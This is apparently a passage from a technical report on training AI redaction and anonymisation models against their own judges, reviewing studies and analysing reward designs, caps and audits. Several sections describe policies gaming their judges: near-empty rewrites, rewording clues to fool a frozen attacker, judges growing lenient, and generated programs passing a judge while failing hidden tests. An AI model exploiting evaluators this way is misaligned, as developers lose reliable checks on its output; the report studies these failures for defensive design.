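A higher cost ratio makes the standard harder to meet. At a ratio of 1,000, masking everything gets the better grade unless the judge detects more than 24% of the false alarms. A developer who raises the penalty for misses to make up for a weak judge therefore has to check that the judge also detects needless masks. Once the policy masks every word in every output, the rewards in each group are equal and GRPO can't correct it. This is one reason Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh put hard constraints in their reward to rule out degenerate rewrites.

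## Redaction systems trained on their own judgments

Redaction can only hide information that is written down. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) gives the example of an online comment that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". The comment contains no name, address or number, and Microsoft's Azure tool for detecting personal information left it unchanged, but a language model can guess from it that the writer lives in Japan.

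Preventing that guess requires rewriting the text. A rewriter misses an error when an attacker can still infer a personal attribute, and it raises a false alarm when it removes harmless meaning. The systems closest to self-rewarding redaction are all rewriters, so their results apply only partly to masking.

### How well current models mask and rewrite

Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models on masking with their R-Score, where 1 is perfect. Large general-purpose models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71, and the best small specialised models reached 0.58. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the large models averaged 0.81, and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77.

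These scores don't show how many sensitive items the models missed. In a document with 100 mandatory items, a score of 0.71 could result from 29 misses and no needless masking, or from no misses and 41 penalty points for needless masking. The participants lost points mainly by masking too much, so their lower score doesn't show that they missed more items than the models.

The R-Score can penalize a false alarm more than a miss. Missing one of the 100 items lowers a perfect score to 0.99. Masking all the harmless text between two items counts as two penalty points if the gap is at least three characters long, which lowers the score to 0.98. The miss is therefore penalized half as much as the false alarm. The SPriV score from the PRvL study ignores false alarms and counts misses by the token, so a missed ten-token address lowers the score ten times as much as a missed one-token surname, regardless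 of which does more harm.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested both masking and rewriting on 514 essays and emails under written security policies. With the help of a language model, annotators listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts and marked those that a policy forbids disclosing. The benchmark counts how many forbidden facts a redactor removes and how many of the others it preserves. A "false positive" in this benchmark is a forbidden fact that survives, which is a miss in this report's terms. The table gives the range across eleven models.

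| Method | Forbidden facts removed | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 35.9–51.6% | 72.8–85.1% |
| Rewriting once | 46.5–72.3% | 48.7–75.2% |
| Rewriting twice | 57.4–80.9% | 37.6–64.8% |

GPT-5-mini removed more forbidden facts than the other models tested, but even after two rewrites 19% of them could still be inferred, and it destroyed 62% of the other facts. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

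Because the benchmark reports the two scores separately, users can apply their own cost ratio. GPT-5-mini's second rewrite removed another 17.5% of the forbidden facts and destroyed another 19.6% of the harmless ones. If harmless facts outnumbered forbidden ones nine to one, as in the invented batch of 100,000 items, the second rewrite would destroy about ten harmless facts for each forbidden one it removed, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 100.

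However, the benchmark can't measure very low miss rates. When Jeon and colleagues removed the evidence for facts from the texts, their automatic grader still marked 2.6% of the facts as inferable. A perfect redactor would therefore score only about 97%.

### SEAL: learning from GPT-4o's attacks

Kim and colleagues built their anonymizer, SEAL, using SynthPAI, a dataset of comments by invented people, labeled by humans for eight attributes: age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-4o guessed the attributes, rewrote the comment to block the correct guesses, and scored how much of the original survived. A small model learned all three tasks by imitating GPT-4o, then trained with DPO on pairs of GPT-4o's rewrites.

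After training, SEAL's small model attacks its own rewrites and revises them without outside help. However, SEAL does not use self-reward, because the training did not use the model's own judgments.

The preferred rewrite in each pair is more private than the rejected one and at least as useful. Because no pair has a more private rewrite that loses more meaning than the other, the model can't learn from these pairs how much meaning to give up to hide an attribute, which is what a cost ratio is supposed to determine.

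In a test on 723 comments by 25 people who were not in the training data, an outside model inferred 0.625 of the attributes before any rewriting, 0.391 after one rewrite and 0.263 after three. On 500 harder texts, where the clues are spread through the context, the share fell from 0.846 to 0.505 after three rewrites. Rewriting for privacy can leave very little of the original meaning. After five rewrites, the comment about vending machines had become "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places".

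### GRASP: training against a frozen copy

Kim and colleagues suggested that a future version of SEAL could train on its own feedback. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh did this in August 2026 with GRASP, which replaces SEAL's DPO stage with GRPO.

1. Llama-3.1-8B learns its three jobs from the same GPT-4o examples that SEAL used.
2. The policy, which starts as a copy of this model, writes eight versions of each of 5,000 training texts.
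3. A frozen copy attacks each version by guessing the listed attributes and stating its confidence.
4. The frozen copy also scores each version for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The average of these scores is the version's utility, from 0 to 1.

If the text has N attributes to hide, the attacker makes confident guesses about n of them, and its average confidence in those guesses is c, the privacy score is

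privacy = 0.7 × (1 − n/N) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

When the attacker makes no confident guess, the score is 1. The reward is

R = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

provided that the utility is at least 0.55 and the rewrite has between half and twice as many words as the original. Otherwise the reward is −1.

The attacker must produce its own guess rather than approve a given claim, like a judge that must answer first. Every confident guess lowers the reward, whether or not it is correct, so this stage needs no true labels. This is also cautious, because it penalises some rewrites that reveal nothing.

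The following invented example shows how the reward treats four versions of a text with two attributes to hide.

| Version | Confident guesses | Average confidence | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| One attribute hidden | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Both hidden, much meaning lost | 0 | – | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Both hidden, too much meaning lost | 0 | – | 0.5 | −1 |

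Above the utility floor, privacy outweighs utility in the reward. Hiding the second attribute raises the reward by 0.50 even though utility falls by 0.3. With eight attributes to hide, hiding one more still adds about 0.08 to the reward if the average confidence stays the same, while the largest drop in utility that the floor allows lowers it by only 0.045.

Below the floor, the order reverses, and a version that hides everything earns much less than the unchanged text, which exposes everything. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh need some penalty of this kind, because without limits the policy drifted towards near-empty rewrites that leaked nothing. But some texts can't be made private without losing most of their meaning, and leaving those exposed earns more reward. When misses do serious harm, it would be better to withhold such a text, which the policy can't do.

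### What an outside attacker could still infer

To test GRASP, the researchers used GLM-5, a much larger model that had no part in the training, as both attacker and judge of utility. The table gives the results for each system's most private round: the average share of attributes that GLM-5 inferred, and GLM-5's score for how much of the meaning survived. In the Claude row, Claude Haiku 4.5 both rewrote the text and ran the attacks that guided the rewriting.

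| | Main set: inferred | Main set: meaning | Hard set: inferred | Hard set: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.620 | 1.00 | 0.781 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.365 | 0.76 | 0.454 | 0.68 |
| SEAL | 0.244 | 0.47 | 0.369 | 0.45 |
| GRASP | 0.195 | 0.42 | 0.332 | 0.36 |

This is good evidence for self-reward. The policy trained only against a frozen 8-billion-parameter copy of itself, yet a far stronger attacker also inferred much less from its rewrites. Any inferences the frozen copy missed did not cancel the average gain.

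The text remained fluent but lost much of its meaning. In one example, the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" became "It can be expensive to find a place to live," which contains no information about the writer.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh score the trade-off by subtracting the relative loss of utility from the relative gain in privacy. On the main set, this score peaked after two rounds of rewriting, when GLM-5 could still infer 26.0% of the attributes. The lowest rate, 19.5%, came after four rounds. The score weights privacy and utility equally, but if the gain in privacy counted just 1.3 times as much as the loss of utility, the fourth round would score higher than the second.

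GRASP's advantage over SEAL is less certain than its advantage over the original text. The study gives two sets of results for the full system on the main set, and these differ by as much as 0.059 at the same round. That is more than the 0.049 gap between GRASP and SEAL at their most private rounds. On the hard set, SEAL was slightly more private in each of the first three rounds, and GRASP was not more private until the fourth. But GRASP preserved more meaning in those early rounds, and its best overall score was higher than SEAL's on both sets, according to GLM-5 and two other judges.

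One attribute, place of birth, seemed to become easier to infer on the main set. GLM-5's accuracy was 0.321 on the original comments and 0.375, 0.5, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.5 after successive rounds of GRASP. The study doesn't give the number of comments behind the last five figures, but it is probably very small. All five are multiples of one eighth, as they would be with eight comments, or with four if a nearly correct guess earned half a point. On the hard set, accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.120, so the rise on the main set is most likely noise. An overall average also reveals little about a type of disclosure this rare.

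### What each part of the reward contributed

The researchers also trained versions of GRASP, each with one component changed. Their summary compares the versions at the round where each had its best overall score, so it can compare one version's second round with another's third. The table shows third-round results for every version.

| Version | Main set: inferred | Main set: utility | Hard set: inferred | Hard set: utility |
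|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 0.388 | 0.905 | 0.564 | 0.917 |
| Full GRASP | 0.234 | 0.730 | 0.377 | 0.773 |
| No confidence term | 0.643 | 0.991 | 0.773 | 0.996 |
| Penalty only for correct guesses | 0.252 | 0.753 | 0.395 | 0.779 |
| No utility floor | 0.215 | 0.650 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| No attacker feedback for the rewriter | 0.239 | 0.693 | 0.356 | 0.717 |
| Four rewrites per group, not eight | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.506 | 0.888 |

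The first two rows isolate the effect of self-reward. Reinforcement learning lowered the inference rate by 0.154 on the main set and 0.187 on the hard set, and utility fell by similar amounts.

Removing the confidence term made the policy's redactions far less private than they had been before reinforcement learning, and GLM-5 inferred about as much from them as from the original text. The ties that the confidence term was meant to break can't fully explain this, because they would only stop the policy from learning, not make it worse.

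The utility score probably then led the policy to change the text less and less. When all eight rewrites tie on privacy, their rewards differ only in utility. Utility has a weight of just 0.1, but GRPO turns even a small difference into full-size advantages. A utility of 0.99 suggests that the policy ended up nearly copying its input.

Penalising only correct guesses, which might seem more accurate, lets the policy also earn the reward by rewording a clue just enough to make the frozen attacker guess wrong. A better attacker may still understand it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that this happened, citing hard-set inference rates of 0.430 when only correct guesses were penalised and 0.377 for the full system. Those figures come from different rounds. In the third round the rates were 0.395 and 0.377, and in the second the full system did marginally worse.

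The study also doesn't report how often the frozen attacker guessed correctly, so it can't show that the policy fooled the attacker. The disguise is a plausible danger and would be a clear example of a policy exploiting what its judge fails to detect, but these numbers are weak evidence that it occurred.

Another result supports self-judgment less than the summary suggests. A version whose rewriter no longer received the attacker's guesses as feedback was more private than the full system on the hard set in all three rounds, although it lost more meaning. The feedback seems to help the model preserve harmless text more than it helps the model find leaks.

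### AgentStealth: a reward that needs true labels

*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar plan a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, generated examples of rewriting and attacking, and Llama-3.1-8B learned from them. The trained model then served as the attacker during reinforcement learning. The reward weights privacy and utility equally. Privacy is 0 if the attacker guesses the true attribute and 1 otherwise, so the reward needs true labels and penalises only correct guesses. Utility is the rewrite's overlap in wording with the original text.

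Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. On 200 test texts, imitation raised the share of attributes that an attacker failed to guess from 52.5% to 62.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 63.7%, a gain well within the uncertainty of a test this small.

The design of the reward may explain why it added so little. The policy wrote only two versions of each text, and the privacy score had only two values. If 63% of versions hid the attribute, independently of each other, both versions would get the same privacy score in 53% of pairs. In these pairs, GRPO would favour the version that shares more words with the original, as strongly as it favours a version that hides the attribute over one that reveals it in the other pairs.

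A second experiment fits this explanation. When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised utility from 0.80 to 0.86 but raised the share of failed guesses only from 52.5% to 53.2%. Such ties are less common in GRASP because it uses graded confidence scores and larger groups, which may be why reinforcement learning helped more there.

### Eraser4RAG: an exponential penalty for leaks

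The reward in *Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises misses much more steeply. The system, Eraser4RAG, rewrites documents before a language model uses them to answer questions. The owner of the documents supplies a list of private facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "lives in" and a town. The reward is

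R = r_pub × e^(−p × r_pri)

where r_pub is the share of public facts that survive and r_pri is the share of private facts that survive. The value of p rises from 20 to 40 during training.

At p = 40, leaving 5% of the private facts in a rewrite multiplies its reward by 0.135. A rewrite that removed every private fact would have to remove 86% of the public ones to lose as much. The reward therefore penalizes missed private facts much more heavily than lost public ones, which the rewards based on agreement and certainty can't do.

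However, the penalty depends on the share of private facts exposed, not on their number or the harm they do. Exposing one private fact out of 20 lowers the reward by 86%, while exposing one out of 100 lowers it by 33%. Exposing a victim's name would therefore reduce the reward less in a file with many other private details. The reward also changes little once a rewrite exposes a large share of the private facts. Going from 10% to 15% exposed lowers it by only about 0.016, so there is little incentive to make partial improvements to the worst documents.

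Despite the steep penalty, the system left in 11.0% to 14.6% of the private relations across four sets of test documents, and it kept 44% to 48% of the public ones. In a separate test, it removed all private names and other standalone private items from 93.7% of documents. Rewriting with GPT-4o kept a similar share of public relations but left in more of the private ones, 16% to 19%.

A separate program, not Eraser4RAG itself, determines the reward by extracting the facts from each rewrite and comparing them with the lists. But the researchers also used this program to measure how many private relations survived, so any facts it fails to extract would be missed in both the training and the test.

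A more independent test used questions about private facts that a language model could answer from the original documents. The model still answered 37% of them when given Eraser4RAG's rewrites of the documents, and 43% when given GPT-4o's. Some of these answers may have come from the model's training data, since the documents were from Wikipedia.

### From average leakage to individual misses

All four systems lowered average leakage, and GRASP shows that a model's own attacks can provide a useful training signal. But leakage is still far too high for a release in which one exposed name can ruin someone's life. After GRASP's most private round, GLM-5 could still infer about a third of the attributes in the hard set. If failures are independent, about 70% of texts with three such attributes would still reveal at least one.

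An inference rate is also an imperfect measure of misses. An attacker can sometimes guess a person's gender or income correctly without any clue in the text, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the rewriter missed something. Text that defeats one attacker may still be unsafe, because another might notice more. This matters especially for published documents, which stay the same while attackers improve. None of the studies establishes an upper limit on the miss rate that a user could rely on.

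The fixed lists of attributes leave a larger gap. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge that they didn't test disclosures outside the eight attributes, such as health or political views. Suppose someone writes that their chemotherapy starts on Tuesday. If the frozen attacker can't guess any of the eight attributes from this, leaving the sentence unchanged earns the maximum reward, and the usual test would also record no leak. Email addresses and bank details, which the Epstein release exposed, aren't on the list either.

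## Reward designs that make misses count

The simplest way to make a policy avoid misses is to penalise them more heavily than false alarms. GRASP does this by assigning nine-tenths of its reward to privacy. But a penalty only applies to misses detected during training, and the clearest successes come from systems trained on true labels.

### Heavier penalties

*SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained small networks to detect ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The data described the behaviour of 1,000 ransomware programs and 1,000 harmless ones. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a false alarm lost 0.5 and a miss lost 2. In the comparison runs, every error lost 1 point.

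The penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, but Ferdous and colleagues point out that the effective ratio is only 2. Either error also forfeits the point for a correct verdict, so a miss lowers the reward by 3 points and a false alarm by 1.5. The detector therefore maximizes its expected reward by flagging any program with at least a one-in-three chance of being ransomware. An effective ratio of 4 would lower that threshold to one in five. To reach an effective ratio of 100 with the other rewards unchanged, the developer would have to deduct 149 points for a miss.

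In one configuration where only the reward changed, the miss rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8% and the false alarm rate rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. The abstract wrongly gives this 43% reduction in misses as the average for all configurations. The average miss rate fell from 3.01% to 2.22%, or by about a quarter. The researchers picked this one configuration for its low miss rate, and with another random seed it falsely flagged 1.7% of the harmless programs.

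Half of the test programs were ransomware, a far higher share than a real computer would encounter. If one program in 10,000 were ransomware, the new reward would add about 3,300 false alarms for each miss it prevented. That tradeoff may still be worthwhile when an attack costs millions, but a developer can't determine it from the penalties.

An uneven reward can also arise by accident. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model gives a verdict, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and states its confidence. If it finds the claim unsupported, it also names the type of error and suggests a fix. The GRPO reward covered all of these parts and used true labels to score the verdict. After training, the model passed 25.4% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%, but flagged 35.9% of supported claims,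 up from 31.8%.

In one place the paper attributes the over-flagging to the reward for naming errors, and in another to the reward for confidence. The first explanation is more plausible, because the confidence reward treats misses and false alarms alike. The reward for naming errors gives a model 0.3 for flagging a supported claim and inventing an error, but nothing for passing an unsupported claim. If the rest of the answer is equally good, a miss loses about 1.1 to 1.2 times as much reward as a false alarm under the published formulas.

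The researchers want to remove this bias. A developer of a redactor might welcome it, since it came with about 96 fewer misses and 35 more false alarms on 1,590 test claims. But nobody chose that ratio, and a similar side reward could increase misses instead. For example, a reward for explaining why each visible item is harmless would reward the policy for leaving more items visible.

Both systems were trained with true labels, so every miss received its full penalty. Under self-reward, the model receives no penalty for misses that the judge cannot detect.

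### A cap on the miss rate

Instead of choosing a penalty, a developer can choose the highest acceptable miss rate and let training find the penalty that achieves it. The task is then to maximise usefulness while keeping misses below a cap. The standard method combines both aims in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = U − λ × (M − c)

Here U is the average usefulness of the outputs, M is the measured share of outputs with a miss, and c is the cap. The multiplier λ is the penalty for a miss. Training updates the policy to raise L, then adjusts the multiplier, with η as the step size:

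λ ← max(0, λ + η × (M − c))

The penalty multiplier rises while the measured miss rate is above the cap and falls while the rate is below it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model trained to limit harmful answers. The multiplier rose until the measured cost fell below the limit, then declined. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which caps how often an agent overspends, derives where such a process can settle. The measured rate equals the cap if the multiplier settles above zero and below any upper limit set on it, and is at or below the cap if the multiplier settles at zero.

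If a developer subtracts λ for each miss, GRPO can weaken the multiplier's effect. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so small differences in usefulness get full weight in groups without misses, however large the penalty is.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by standardising usefulness and misses separately before combining them with weights that add to 1. If the weight on misses rises to 0.9, a group without misses has a tenth of its usual influence. They report that the method kept behaviour closer to the specified limits in a grid game, a driving simulation and mathematics problems, without reducing performance. The study of overspending agents instead drops the division by the standard deviation.

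None of this helps with misses that the system doesn't measure. If a judge notices 21% of misses and the cap is 0.1%, training can settle at a true miss rate of about 0.48%. A developer who knows the detection rate can lower the cap to compensate, as long as the judge overlooks misses at random.

A cap can be worse than a fixed penalty. Suppose 2% of documents expose a name, the judge detects a fifth of these, and the cap is 0.5%. The measured rate is 0.4%, which is below the cap, so the multiplier falls towards zero and training stops penalising even the leaks that the judge detects. The same happens if the policy learns to write leaks that the judge misses, because the penalty falls with the measured rate.

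People could instead measure the miss rate on a sample, since the multiplier depends only on the average. But the policy update still requires a judgment on each output. If the judge missed all the remaining leaks, the multiplier would keep rising without teaching the policy to mask them.

Very low caps also make the updates noisy. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, about 77% of batches of 256 outputs contain no misses.

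### Learning only from rejections

With penalties and caps, a policy can still earn reward for a leak that the judge accepts. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, remove that reward. Their method, NOPO, dates from November 2026. It makes rejected outputs less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. For each rejected output, the loss is

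(2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is the log-probability of the output under the current policy minus its log-probability under the initial model, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. The slope of the loss is 1 while the two probabilities are equal and approaches zero as the output becomes less likely, which keeps training from suppressing the same failure indefinitely.

NOPO averages this loss over the group, counting accepted outputs as zero, and multiplies the average by the share of outputs that the judge accepted. If the judge rejects 4 of 16 outputs, the multiplier is 0.75. If it rejects all 16, the multiplier is zero, because the group contains no acceptable alternative. A group has the most influence when the judge rejects half of its outputs.

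The method assumes that rejections are more trustworthy than acceptances. Xu and colleagues tested this before training with two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

| Check | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that it rejected | Accepted outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs | 100% | 82.5–91.4% | 19.7–66.8% |
| Format and domain checks for logic puzzles | 100% | 34.8–56.2% | 73.0–77.5% |
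| Qwen3-4B checking its own mathematics | 95.8% | 12.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B checking its own mathematics | 97.4% | 8.8% | 44.4% |

The self-verifiers were nearly always right when they rejected an answer, but they caught only about one wrong answer in ten, partly because they were following a prompt instruction to pass a solution if unsure about an error. When misses are far worse than false alarms, a redaction judge should usually reject if unsure.

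How often a rejection is right also depends on how common errors are. Nearly half of the answers were wrong, and the figures in the table imply that the 4B verifier wrongly rejected about 0.5% of correct answers and the 8B verifier about 0.2%. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 redactions, of which 100 contain a leak. The 4B verifier would reject about 12 leaking redactions and 53 clean ones, so only 19% of its rejections would be right. About 30% of the 8B verifier's rejections would be right, so with either verifier NOPO would mostly suppress good redactions.

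For the main results, the researchers measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem, averaged over five benchmarks. NOPO raised this from 46.9% to 52.9% for the 4B model and from 44.9% to 52.1% for the 8B model, while GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%. The models were trained and tested on the same problems, but NOPO also did better than GRPO on programming benchmarks that the models hadn't been trained on.

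NOPO's advantage nearly disappeared on the mathematics benchmark, the only one where the model checked its own answers. NOPO scored 75.3% against GRPO's 74.4% with the 4B model, and 76.5% against 77.0% with the 8B model. NOPO learns little from a judge that rejects so few wrong answers.

A redactor releases a single version, so success in one of 16 attempts is also the wrong measure for it. On one programming benchmark, NOPO solved 26.9% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 37.2% for GRPO and 25.0% before training. On another, it solved 25.3%, slightly less than before training.

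NOPO therefore works better with checks that can establish a leak with near certainty. If the case files list the victims' names, software can reject any redaction that leaves one visible, much as a public test rejects a faulty program, without relying on the policy's judgment. The developer still has to watch for needless masking, because penalizing only leaks gives the policy no incentive to leave anything visible.

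### Judging before seeing the redaction

Commit-first judging, the method described earlier in which the judge answers before comparing, changes the verdict itself. In redaction it could work as follows.

1. The judge reads the original document and lists every item it would mask.
2. The system stores the list before the judge sees the policy's version.
3. Software compares the list with the policy's masks, item by item. An item that only the judge marked is a suspected miss, and one that only the policy masked is a suspected false alarm.

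The comparison has to be item by item because two good redactions of a long document will rarely match exactly. The experiments in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used short answers that software could match exactly, and the paper leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

The policy can't change the judge's list, but the judge's false alarms now count as the policy's misses. Suppose the policy and the judge each perform like Redactor A in the earlier batch, missing 100 sensitive items and masking 1,800 harmless ones. If the judge correctly lists 21 of the policy's misses and its false alarms are unrelated to the policy's, it will also list about 1,760 harmless items that the policy left visible. If the policy loses 100 points for each suspected miss, harmless items would account for 99% of the lost points, and the policy would learn to mask the harmless items that the judge lists.

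A better list would include the judge's probability p that each item is sensitive. The reward can then deduct 100 × p for leaving an item visible and 1 − p for masking it. Under this reward, the policy does best by masking items whose probability is above the earlier 1% threshold. This works only if the judge's low probabilities are accurate.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested what happens when the judge's answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and the best ones seeded the next round. The score combined the judge's assessment with the program's results on visible tests, while hidden tests checked whether the program was correct. A program counted as gamed if it scored well but failed a hidden test.

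| Task | Gamed with ordinary judging, of 96 | Gamed with commit-first judging, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations such as "2h30m" | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Each cell gives the results of two runs. On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and praised it. Having the judge commit to its own answer first removed the problem, because that answer was correct. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted invalid durations, and commit-first judging made the results worse. In one run, the final programs had the same correctness as the judge's answer, 0.667, but their scores averaged 0.99.

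The success on the first task may have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve it three times, only one answer was correct. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times and was barely fooled even when judging in the ordinary way. A stronger general model is therefore not always the better judge for a given task. Having a judge do the task itself and scoring its answers with hidden tests cost only pennies and identified the task on which commit-first judging would fail.

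For redaction, the equivalent failure is a name that both the judge and the policy miss, as in the earlier "Jordan" example. When the judge is a copy of the policy, commit-first judging amounts to comparing two redactions by the same model. This resembles a reward for agreement, except that the developer can penalise the two kinds of disagreement differently.

### A second reviewer or a jury

A different model might catch errors that the policy misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces, so a new Claude session served as the same-model reviewer.

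| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside reviewer also has to be good at the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside reviewer, scored lower than Claude on a measure that combines precision and recall.

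The mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, also missed 65 of the 150 errors. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Missing functions, the errors most like an absent mask, were especially hard to notice, and no reviewer in Song's breakdown by error type found more than 21% of them.

The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The documents were in Korean, and the program credited findings partly by matching keywords against Korean descriptions. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have failed to credit some correct findings. It also credited findings near the right line without checking that they described the error.

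Asking the same judge several times is cheaper, but adds little if the answers repeat the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated judgments in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, majority voting would not have helped it even if its errors had been independent. The stronger evidence is that predictions assuming independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that included the correlation were off by 0.8. Juries drawn from different model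 families also did worse than independence would predict.

Yang and colleagues' model of correlated votes shows how this could affect redaction. Suppose a single vote detects 21% of leaks and the system collects five votes.

| Rule and correlation | Leaks noticed |
|---|---|
| Majority must object, independent votes | 7% |
| Any objection is enough, independent votes | 69% |
| Any objection is enough, correlation 0.7 | 32% |
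| Any objection is enough, correlation 0.95 | 23% |

A majority rule makes detection worse even when the votes are independent, because most jurors miss most leaks. When the cost ratio is high, a single objection should usually be enough to reject a redaction, although this also increases wrongful rejections. At the correlation measured for Qwen3, four more votes would gain only about two percentage points. The correlations were measured on choosing between answers, so they could be different for a redaction judge.

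### Freezing or updating the judge

As described earlier, a policy can learn what a frozen judge overlooks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that this also happened with models larger than 4 billion parameters. A frozen 8-billion-parameter judge went from the strictest to the most lenient, accepting 44% of wrong answers before the policy was trained and 93% afterwards. A 14-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate rose from 60% to 89%.

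A frozen commit-first judge avoids this decline if it never sees the policy's version. Its list for each document depends only on the original, so the developer can have it write all the lists before training starts. The lists may contain errors, but training can't add more. However, the policy then learns to reproduce the frozen copy's decisions under the developer's chosen costs. The policy can stop skipping names by accident or become more cautious about doubtful ones, but it can't learn to recognise a name that the frozen copy confidently considers harmless.

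Updating the judge could correct such errors if the new training data contained them, but it can also make the judge worse at finding other errors. In a second experiment, on fact-checking, Yuan and colleagues updated a 7-billion-parameter checker over four rounds, first by adding rules to its prompt and then by training it on examples aimed at its weaknesses. Its score rose from 57.1 to 72.0 on a benchmark of invented facts but fell from 68.8 to 56.4 on a benchmark of common misconceptions. The average over four benchmarks barely changed, from 70.5 to 71.4.

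A redaction judge could similarly get better at spotting account numbers but start to overlook job titles that identify someone. If it learns only from its own verdicts, nothing in training will reveal the loss. Developers should therefore test each new version on every kind of leak the old one could detect, including those the update didn't target.

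## Measuring the miss rate with outside labels

A self-judge can count the misses it detects, but the harm from a release comes from the ones it passes. If the judge flags 21 exposed names, the batch may contain 21 or 1,000, and there is no way to tell which from the judge's verdicts. To find out, someone outside the loop has to label some of the text, and the choice of text matters.

### Why people have to read what the judge passed

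To measure the miss rate, people have to check some outputs that the judge didn't flag, even though errors are easiest to find among the flagged ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for filters that pick items for later review, such as a search that selects documents for a lawsuit. However many of the selected items people label, the labels put no useful limit on how many relevant items the filter left out.

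An audit of misses has to sample the text the judge passed, since that is what the system would release. Labels on flagged outputs show only how often the judge's objections are right. Suppose two batches have the same flagged outputs with the same labels, but the passed text contains no leaks in one batch and thousands in the other. No calculation based on the flagged outputs and their labels can tell the two batches apart.

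### False omission rate and miss rate

The **false omission rate** is the number of misses (sensitive items left visible) divided by the number of all items left visible. The miss rate is the same number divided by the number of all sensitive items. The invented batch of 100,000 items shows how the two differ.

| | Items left visible | Misses | False omission rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
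| Redactor A | 88,300 | 100 | 0.11% | 1% |
| Redactor B | 82,820 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Mask nothing | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 100% |

The false omission rate always looks smaller than the miss rate here because harmless items dominate the visible text. If 100 of the 100,000 items were sensitive, a redactor that masked nothing would have a false omission rate of 0.1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning about measuring misses as a share of all items. If 1% of items are relevant and misses are shown to make up at most 0.5% of all items, half of the relevant items could still be missing.

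An auditor needs the total number of sensitive items to convert one rate into the other. The auditor can estimate this total by also sampling the masked items and checking how many are sensitive.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose people check n sensitive items, drawn independently, and find that the redactor masked them all. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of such a clean result is

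(1 − q)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 sensitive items with no misses. An audit that allows one miss needs about 4,740 items, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The auditor has to set the number of allowed misses beforehand, because extending a failed audit until it passes makes the bound invalid.

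A redactor can also meet the target and still fail the audit. A redactor with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 items without a miss only 22% of the time.

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) report in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* that hospital doctors could read and redact about 18,000 words of text an hour, containing about 90 sensitive items. At that speed, one reader would need about 33 hours to find 3,000 sensitive items.

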